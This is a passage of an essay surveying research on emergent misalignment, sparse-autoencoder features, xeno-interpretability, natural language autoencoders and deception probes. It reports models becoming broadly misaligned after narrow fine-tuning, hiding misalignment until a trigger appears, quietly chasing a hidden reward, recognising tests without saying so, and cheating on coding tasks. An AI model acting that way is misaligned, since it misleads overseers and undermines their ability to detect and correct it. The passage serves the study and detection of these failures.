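The feature with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering GPT-4o along it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other features relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also behave badly in other ways.

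In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering an aligned model along a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for the features' origins, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

Another group, Soligo and colleagues, compared several misaligned versions of one Qwen model, each trained on a different dataset. For each version, they took the difference *v* between its average activity and the original model's. The cosine similarity between these differences, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.8 in nearly every layer. They then removed one version's direction from its activity while it ran, replacing *h* with

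*h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*,

where *u* is *v* scaled to length 1. As Nadaf recounts, this cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two versions trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. All of these versions came from one original model, however, so the experiment doesn't show that separately built models share a direction.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before any bad training by having the untouched Qwen model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in the model's activity gave a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding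 the directions to the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the model that couldn't use these directions also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so Nadaf may have removed its ability to play any bad character.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write flawed code and change nothing else. One explanation for why it doesn't is that it treats the training answers as evidence about who is writing. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is a reckless character, who writes flawed code 90% of the time, and 99% that it is a careful one, who does so 5% of the time. After three flawed programs, the probability of the reckless character is

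0.01 × 0.9³ / (0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.05³) ≈ 98%.

If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would write it about equally often, and the probability would stay near 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out this calculation, but the calculation shows how a change in one quantity could affect answers on every subject, and why the educational requests might prevent that change.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, state a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, because it finds that directions for character traits form early in a model's original training and can still steer the finished model. *Character as a Latent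 Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on a consistent bad character causes stronger misalignment than training on errors, although its evidence from inside the models is only correlational.

Alternatively, the breadth may be a by-product. Training pushes the model in whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding by Soligo and colleagues that fits both explanations. Measures of efficiency and stability suggest that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They found no version that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere, though they tried only one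 kind of variation.

### What evaluators now test for

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, but a test of refusals can miss emergent misalignment because the harm appears in answers to innocent questions. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a standard test with harmful requests on emergently misaligned models and saw no strong signal. So evaluators who know the concept also ask a fine-tuned model innocent questions about boredom, money or dinner guests.

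The concept spread with a ready-made test (the eight questions and the scoring rule), much as François Chollet's definition of intelligence did. The test then became too crude. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. Fine-tuning must cause an increase in misaligned behaviour, both the questions and the harmful content must lie outside the training subject, and the change must not just be a loss of ability. Under this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice isn't emergently misaligned just because it gives more bad medical advice.

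Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery (sycophancy). If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

the share of the possible increase that actually happened. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 10% to 55% both score 0.5.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen's score may be so low partly because the training method left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged. Even among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, produced an average rate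 of 0.00 on those questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

### Early warnings and hidden misalignment

Developers can monitor persona features during training. Wang and colleagues trained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the models' answers to the test questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code.

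Researchers can also partly predict how far the effect will spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate of unsafe answers inside the training subject (*p*) and outside it (*q*) often follow a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(*q*) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. If *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time on its training subject would do so about 16% of the time elsewhere.

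Wang and colleagues almost entirely reversed emergent misalignment in a GPT-4o model by training it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Steering appears to be less effective. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it towards honesty made it more honest than the original model, but 21% to 24% of its answers were still misaligned, so dishonesty seems to be only part of what had changed.

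The educational control also resembles a preventive method called inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour expected. Anthropic has used this method to train its own models. But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation, diluting bad data with good data, and retraining on good data afterwards can all hide misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 25% of the time when a prompt told it to format its answers as Python text. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

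Dubiński and colleagues call this "conditional misalignment", so researchers have already had to subdivide the new concept. To choose the right questions, an evaluator now has to know roughly what a model was trained on.

### Objections to the term

Some critics think the term "emergent misalignment" groups unlike things. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd data. Misaligned answers made up 5.88% of the total after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on toilet-themed material. If a villainous character explains the effect of insecure code, it is hard to see why a taste for unfashionable art would have a similar effect. These models may simply have lost some of their earlier safety training. Gupta and colleagues also rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment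 rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Three of these critics later helped build EMERGE, which addresses some of their objections by measuring lost ability separately and comparing twelve of the thirteen datasets with harmless versions. The harmless versions had almost no effect. But they contained good answers rather than odd ones to the same requests, so the result about aesthetic preferences still needs an explanation.

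The word "emergent" is also disputed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Nadaf, however, detected a slight push towards misaligned answers in the first step of training on insecure code, although it was not yet visible in the model's output. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger models more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size.

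*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation, because misalignment weakens as a question's representation in the model gets further from the training data. This makes the effect less mysterious, but the concept is still useful, because before 2025 nobody was measuring how far apart Python requests and questions about boredom are in a model's representations.

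Rao and colleagues doubt that the effect is as easy to reverse as it looked. In their experiments, a model recovered quickly and then resisted further bad training, but the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Nadaf replies that Rao and colleagues had generated the mismatched good answers themselves, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the original finding that bad data causes misalignment. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how long a quick repair lasts.

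A broader complaint is that words borrowed from human psychology suggest motives that experiments haven't established. Gupta and colleagues accept that such words are a quick way to warn the public, and that weak evidence can justify precautions. They ask researchers to define the words in each study and to say whether they have shown a behaviour, its consequences or its cause. "Persona" needs the same care as "misalignment", especially since Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about AI systems in human terms.

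### Who draws the boundary

Emergent misalignment is a fairly good example of fitting a concept to a model. The model generalised from flawed code to violent advice, and people learned to expect this only after seeing it. They could still explain it with existing words, which counts against the stronger claim that human vocabulary can't describe AI.

But people decided which answers were harmful. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts, and they deliberately excluded answers that only expressed a wish for more power. Another team could reasonably include those answers, and measuring GPT-4o would not show which team was right. Pathologists could check the tumour adipose feature against patients' deaths, but evaluators have no comparable outcome for deciding where misalignment begins.

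The grouping also varies between models. Domingues and colleagues found a large shift in deception (0.425) and almost none in anything else in Gemma-4-31B, whereas Ministral-3-14B got substantially worse on seven of the eight behaviours. Even within GPT-4o, training on insecure code led to more talk of control and privacy violations, while training on bad advice led to more harmful recommendations. The term "emergent misalignment" describes a way that harm spreads, but evaluators still have to find out which harms spread in each case.

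The concept also doesn't match any single feature that Wang and colleagues found. Steering GPT-4o along the toxic persona feature made it recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, while steering along a sarcasm feature could increase falsehoods. It is unclear whether such features are stable units, but they can still reveal problems that the usual test misses. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive, and its toxic persona feature was more active than before that training. That increase would be a good reason to investigate the model.

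## Model features that have no human name

The "toxic persona" feature was easy to name because people recognised the villains that activated it. Many features are harder to recognise, and researchers who search the same model twice often get two different lists of features. This is a problem for anyone who wants human concepts to follow a model's groupings, because the groupings can change from one search to the next.

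### Dictionaries that change with size and starting point

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder have to choose how many features its dictionary will contain. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. The researchers inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature helped the smaller dictionary rebuild the model's activity more accurately, it carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. In the second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest.

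Other features change form as the dictionary grows:

- They split. Earlier researchers had seen one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, become three in a larger dictionary, one of them for digits.
- They merge. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine, such as "blue square". Training rewards this because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two.
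- They absorb one another. A feature for words starting with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a feature for "lion" has taken over that case. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe this effect but found no sign of it in their own dictionaries, perhaps because the standard test suits a different part of the network.

Leask and colleagues also trained a small autoencoder on the features of a large one. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. These parts were often recognisable. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the large autoencoder's features, so the Einstein feature may contain something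 that its parts leave out.

If dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, that alone doesn't show that a model lacks settled structure. Biologists sort the same animals into species, genera and families, and all three levels can be useful. Disagreement between dictionaries of the same size is more worrying, and Paulo and Belrose found it. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model activity, in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same close match in the other dictionary by two separate measures. In Pythia 160M, a small model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

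Many of the unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly reliably when the feature would be active. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never have thought to name the first feature.

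A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), partly explains the disagreement. The researchers trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ.

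Removing the unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They did this because the unstable features were active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Explanations of them mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

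As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided that region differently. To show that this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

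More training helped, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activity less accurately. So how stable a feature looks depends partly on the autoencoder. It also depends on what the model has learned, because stable features nearly vanished when the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights.

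It therefore seems reasonable to name a feature that keeps reappearing across runs, and to be wary of naming one found in a single run. If only the region is stable, naming the whole region would be safer than naming any one direction in it.

### Whether separate models agree

Even a perfectly stable dictionary of features describes only one model. Whether its names would fit the next model depends on how similar the groupings are in models trained separately, and researchers disagree about that.

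The best-known optimistic view is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical picture of reality, even if the models learn from different kinds of data. Photographs and text both contain information about the same world, so a model trained on photographs and one trained on text might come to represent it in similar ways.

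The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that there are a limited number of useful summaries of the world, that many different kinds of learner will find them, and that ordinary human concepts are mostly such summaries. For example, a gas contains a vast number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict nearly everything they care about from its temperature and pressure. If the hypothesis is right, capable models should arrive at many human concepts without anyone training them to. But the whale-oil case suggests that there can be more than one good summary of the same thing, and a model might learn the merchant's concept of a fish, the zoologist's, or both.

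A 2026 result by Gröger, Wen and Brbić weakens the Platonic hypothesis. They adjusted the usual measures of similarity for model size, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) recounts. After this adjustment, the evidence for global convergence was much weaker, but models still agreed about local neighbourhoods, meaning which items lie close to each other. Gröger and colleagues call this the "Aristotelian" representation hypothesis.

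Suppose two models both place cod next to herring and dolphins next to porpoises, but one puts the two pairs close together and the other puts them far apart. The models agree about which animals are neighbours but not about the overall arrangement. An overseer could probably transfer a narrow concept such as "cod-like fish" from one model to the other. Transferring a broad concept such as "fish" would be riskier, because its boundary depends on how the groups relate.

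Agreement between models also wouldn't make a feature intelligible to people. Two chess engines could rely on the same property of a position even if no grandmaster could say what it was. Pierucci and colleagues treat the form of a representation, how widely models share it, and whether people can understand it as separate questions. They also describe a learned map of smells that predicts responses in distantly related animal species. The map has evidently captured some widespread structure, yet many people find smells hard to name. If models converged on a feature, a concept for it would be more worth learning because it would apply to more than one model, but people would still have to learn it.

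### Xeno-interpretability

Pierucci and colleagues proposed in September 2026 that researchers should look for representations that no human concept fits. They call these "xeno-representations", from the Greek for "foreign", and the study of them "xeno-interpretability". They write *M* for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are what remains:

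*X* = *M* \ *H*.

This *H* leaves out human concepts that the model lacks, whereas Kim's human circle includes them. Pierucci and colleagues also exclude arbitrary patterns in a model's activity. They count a pattern as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and affects what the model computes.

The proposal is most useful where it distinguishes locating a representation from saying what it means. Researchers can locate one by giving its coordinates or a procedure that detects it. They can then measure when it is active and what happens when they change it, without describing what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model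 might group them by something more specific.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because of how they search. Probes and steering directions usually start from something people can already describe, and even when a method needs no labels, researchers tend to judge its results by whether people can name them. Pierucci and colleagues compare Fermi's question about extraterrestrial life to the question of why researchers keep finding representations that look human when so many others are possible.

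This criticism is largely fair. Gerasimov and colleagues' control experiment suggests that a plausible name is weaker evidence than it seems, because automatic explanations could score well even for features of a GPT-2 with random weights. However, the same study gives a reason to doubt that nameless features make up much of what models use. Stable features, which had most of the effect on the model's predictions, were also easier to explain, with 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable features. If many important features were indescribable, the opposite pattern would have been more likely, at least in a model as small as GPT-2.

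Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed xeno-representation. The examples they name are hypothetical, and they say that a recent incident with one of Anthropic's models is not an example. In that incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation after it had reached real computer systems. The incident shows only that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its behavior.

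To find a real case, researchers would look for a structure that recurs across many contexts, changes the model's behaviour in a specific way when altered, and resists every attempt at a stable description. They can establish the first two with ordinary experiments, but not the third, because someone may later find a description that works, and the structure would then no longer qualify. The tumour adipose feature, for example, was an unnamed cluster with a high risk score until pathologists looked at typical patches.

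The definition also covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that people *currently* have no concept for some of a model's representations. That is quite plausible, and people can often fix this by learning a new concept. The stronger claim is that people are *incapable* of forming one, and Pierucci and colleagues offer no evidence for it. Their examples add to the confusion. The first, an "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a particular spelling feature. It is odd, but they say that people could describe it completely, so by their definition it belongs in *H*.

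They suggest that such representations might arise when developers train models to cooperate. A message then only has to be useful to the model that receives it, so nothing keeps its meaning close to ordinary language. In an earlier experiment they cite, agents that started with human language drifted away from it once training rewarded only success at a shared task. Developers therefore have reason to watch for private vocabularies, although these can still refer to ordinary things.

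### What the counting argument proves

Pierucci and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical argument:

1. Let *Z* be the set of all states that a model's activity could be in at some point in its computation. A property, such as "the model is about to refuse", picks out some of those states, so every possible property corresponds to a subset of *Z*.
2. People communicate in finite strings of symbols. There are infinitely many such strings, but one could put them all in a numbered list.
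3. If *Z* is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list could include all its subsets.
4. So some properties have no finite description.

A real computer has only finitely many states. If there are *N* states, there are 2^*N* properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it, but most would need impossibly long descriptions. For example, ten units that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, properties. With 30 symbols, people can write only about 10¹⁴⁸ different strings of up to 100 characters, so nearly all the properties of those ten units lack a description that short.

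This is correct, but it is also true of ten light switches, which nobody thinks contain concepts beyond human understanding. Counting the distinctions that someone could draw between states doesn't show that a trained model draws any of the indescribable ones.

Every distinction that a trained model computes has a finite description, so none is among the properties that Cantor's theorem shows have no such description. Pierucci and colleagues count mathematics and computer code as descriptions. If a model responds whenever *v* · *h* is greater than 2, that formula, with the numbers in *v* written out, is a finite description of the property. At worst, the description is the model's entire code and weights.

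People may lack a description that is short enough to understand. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model uses distinctions without such a description is an empirical question. Counting possible properties does little to answer it.

### Turning activity into sentences

Researchers at Anthropic have developed two methods meant to put a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced the first, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activity *h* from a single point in a text and writes a description *z*. The other receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activity, *R*(*z*). Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction error ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²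 small. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check whether a description is accurate, so the researchers treat a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

They measure success by the share of the variance in the activity that survives the trip through language:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activity. After some initial training on summaries of text, the score was 0.3 to 0.4. By the end, it was 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

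Some of the 20% to 40% of the models' activity that the descriptions missed may be ordinary detail rather than something alien, because the score was still rising slowly as training continued and each description had to be under about 500 tokens. The score of 60% to 80% may also overstate how much of the activity people could put into words. A description might identify a state without explaining it, much as a street address identifies a house without showing what it looks like.

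A more basic worry is that the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the words' ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, however, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Accurate reconstruction alone therefore doesn't keep descriptions readable. The garbled text isn't evidence of alien concepts, though, because it may have encoded familiar content.

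The descriptions often contain false details. One description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they were about general themes rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several points in the text.

Despite these errors, the descriptions have revealed things that the models did not write. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to look for training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found some. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number, and the descriptions mentioned the reward even though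 its answers never did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activity and steered the model along the difference, which made odd answers much more common.

Researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. They took descriptions from 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any description indicated that it did. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never wrote that it was being tested. In ordinary coding conversations, they flagged 4%. The method can also miss responses it should flag. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it flagged fewer responses than a simple reading of the model's own words did.

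In all these cases, the model's output left out something that people could easily put into words. This makes it less likely that such omissions usually reflect concepts that humans lack. The cases can't rule out such concepts, though, because the researchers trained the describer to write readable English, and it would presumably describe an unfamiliar state in the nearest familiar terms.

### Words that a model is ready to say

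The second method, the Jacobian lens, finds words that a pattern of activity makes a model more likely to use, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by asking how a small change in the activity *h* at layer ℓ and position *t* would alter the final layer at the same or a later position *t*′. They average this effect over many positions and 1,000 texts:

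*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*.

Multiplying a new pattern of activity by *J*_ℓ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's output step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. Averaging separates a general tendency to output "rabbit" from the effect of one particular sentence.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional". Removing the corresponding patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

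Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for activity that a few of these word directions can account for. Most of the model's features lie outside it. When the researchers suppressed J-space, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex reasoning. Anthropic adds that J-space patterns affect such reasoning despite being smaller than other representations. A small part of the activity can therefore matter a great deal, which is another reason for caution about the 60% to 80% figure.

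A representation outside the J-space is not necessarily a xeno-representation. Correct grammar doesn't depend on the J-space, for example, and linguists have plenty of words for grammar. Pierucci and colleagues are interested in what people can understand, but the lens measures what a model is ready to say. It also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. A feature that neither method can describe is worth investigating, but it may be a familiar concept that takes two words to name.

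### Using a feature without a description

An overseer can use a feature before anyone can describe it. Suppose a company's model handles refunds, and an engineer finds a feature that is often active shortly before the model makes a mistake. Nobody can say what it represents, so the engineer calls it "feature 4117". It was active in 200 of 10,000 past conversations, and 60 of those 200 ended in a wrong decision, compared with 98 of the other 9,800. If staff reviewed every conversation in which the feature was active, they would review 2% of conversations and catch 60 of the 158 mistakes, or 38%.

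The engineer should check these figures on new conversations, because anyone who searches through thousands of features will find some that predict mistakes only by chance. To learn whether the feature contributes to the mistakes, the engineer could also change its activity and compare the results with those of equally large changes in random directions. Pierucci and colleagues recommend both precautions. They add that setting a feature to zero doesn't necessarily remove what it represents, so the engineer would need to justify whatever value replaces it.

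The instability of dictionaries matters less here than it did for naming, because the engineer can save the direction itself. A different dictionary wouldn't change how well that direction predicts mistakes in the same model, but retraining the model could, so the company would have to repeat the tests after every update.

This arrangement still depends on human concepts. The feature has no description, so the engineer needs the concept of a "wrong refund decision" to have any reason to prefer one level of activity to another. If the feature were linked only to an outcome that people couldn't describe either, the company could record the outcome but couldn't tell whether to encourage or suppress it.

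A nameless feature isn't enough to justify some decisions. A customer who was denied a refund is entitled to ask why, and "feature 4117 was active" gives them nothing to dispute. The company can reasonably use the feature to choose which cases a person reviews, but that person then needs a reason for the decision that the customer can understand.

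## Deception and the standard that overseers apply

A customer who didn't get a refund may ask whether the company's model lied. The company can use a named feature to answer that only if the feature covers the same cases the customer would call lying. Deception is among the failures that overseers most want to catch, but it is unusually hard to compare with anything inside a model because the ordinary concept depends on what a speaker believes and wants.

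### What makes a statement a lie

People usually call a statement a lie when the speaker believes it is false and wants the hearer to believe it. A seller who says "Your parcel left yesterday" while looking at the parcel on the shelf has lied, even if the customer doesn't believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. If the seller is looking at the wrong parcel and the customer's did leave yesterday, the statement is accidentally true, but the seller was still trying to deceive the customer.

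Deception requires that somebody end up with a false belief, but a true statement can be enough to create one. For example, "Our policy is to post parcels within a day" may be true and still mislead a customer whose parcel is stuck.

With a language model, the misled hearer is the easiest part to establish, since researchers can ask people what they believe after reading a reply. Belief and intent are much harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label, for three reasons:

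- The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without considering what they think, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.
- The model may be playing a part. One benchmark casts it as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would.
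- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to talk out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. "I am Qwen" may then have been an honest mistake.

Many researchers therefore ignore intent and look for statements that a model believes are false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, call such a statement a lie, though they acknowledge that everyday usage typically also requires an intention to deceive. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and otherwise answers the question correctly.

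Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where they say that a model lies when it contradicts what its default assistant character believes. By this definition, a model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request lies whenever it stays in character, although few people would call an actor a liar for that. They revised the concept of a lie to suit the safety oversight of models, because readers see the same false content whatever caused it.

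*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) instead sets "deception" aside and uses the term "knowing falsehood" for a statement that a model believes is false, a target that Smith and colleagues had already discussed. This adds a concept without revising the concept of deception.

### Questions that a model can't answer in our terms

All of these definitions except the one in the audit study assume that a model has beliefs about the matter in question. Work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report things it knows that people can't see, shows why this assumption can fail. The Alignment Research Center introduced the problem in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening.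 The model may "know" about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to tell us.

A model trained to answer questions could learn to do either of two things, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee the first of these, even if all the feedback is correct. The argument runs roughly as follows:

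1. Developers can give direct feedback only on things they can observe.
2. On those questions, an honest model and one that says whatever its evaluators would accept can do equally well.
3. If training selects only for good performance, it has no reason to prefer the honest model.
4. The two may then give different answers to questions that the developers can't check.

The proof covers only methods that depend on a model's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to alternatives such as probes, which read the model's internal activity. It also doesn't show that dishonesty is likely.

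But an overseer who looks inside an AI still faces a second difficulty. The AI's model of the world and a human's may divide the world into different things and properties, which researchers call an ontology mismatch. ARC describes the core of the problem as learning to map between the two models. Friedl and colleagues' framework leaves this difficulty out, because every variable in it has a unique name and each question uses the name of the variable it is about.

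Suppose an overseer asks a shop's model whether a parcel has been delivered. The model tracks a quantity that predicts whether the customer will contact the shop again, but it has never learned to track arrival. The quantity is low when the customer has the parcel or it was left with a neighbour, and also when the parcel is lost and the customer has given up. Translating "delivered" as "this quantity is low" would work for nearly every parcel, but not for a lost one whose owner has given up.

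When asked about the lost parcel, the model says that it arrived. The answer is false, but it doesn't contradict any belief the model holds, because nothing in the model represents the parcel as missing. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not flag it. The mismatch between human concepts and the model's representations makes the answer false and also prevents a test of honesty from catching the error.

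Nobody knows how common such cases are. Researchers can often use a model's internal activity to separate true from false statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, so models probably have something close to the human distinction for those facts. This is less certain for statements about a model's own goals and motives.

### How well probes detect lies

Early results in detecting deception were promising. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive from honest arguments. Their accuracy exceeded 90% in the best case but was no better than chance in the smallest models. The paper also found many separate directions that encode the single human concept of deception, between 20 and nearly 100 depending on the model.

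Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found similar variety when they tested probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. A standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 and the best single probe had 0.721, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Picking the best probe for each collection in hindsight raised the average to 0.797. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe built for it. They also note that earlier probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

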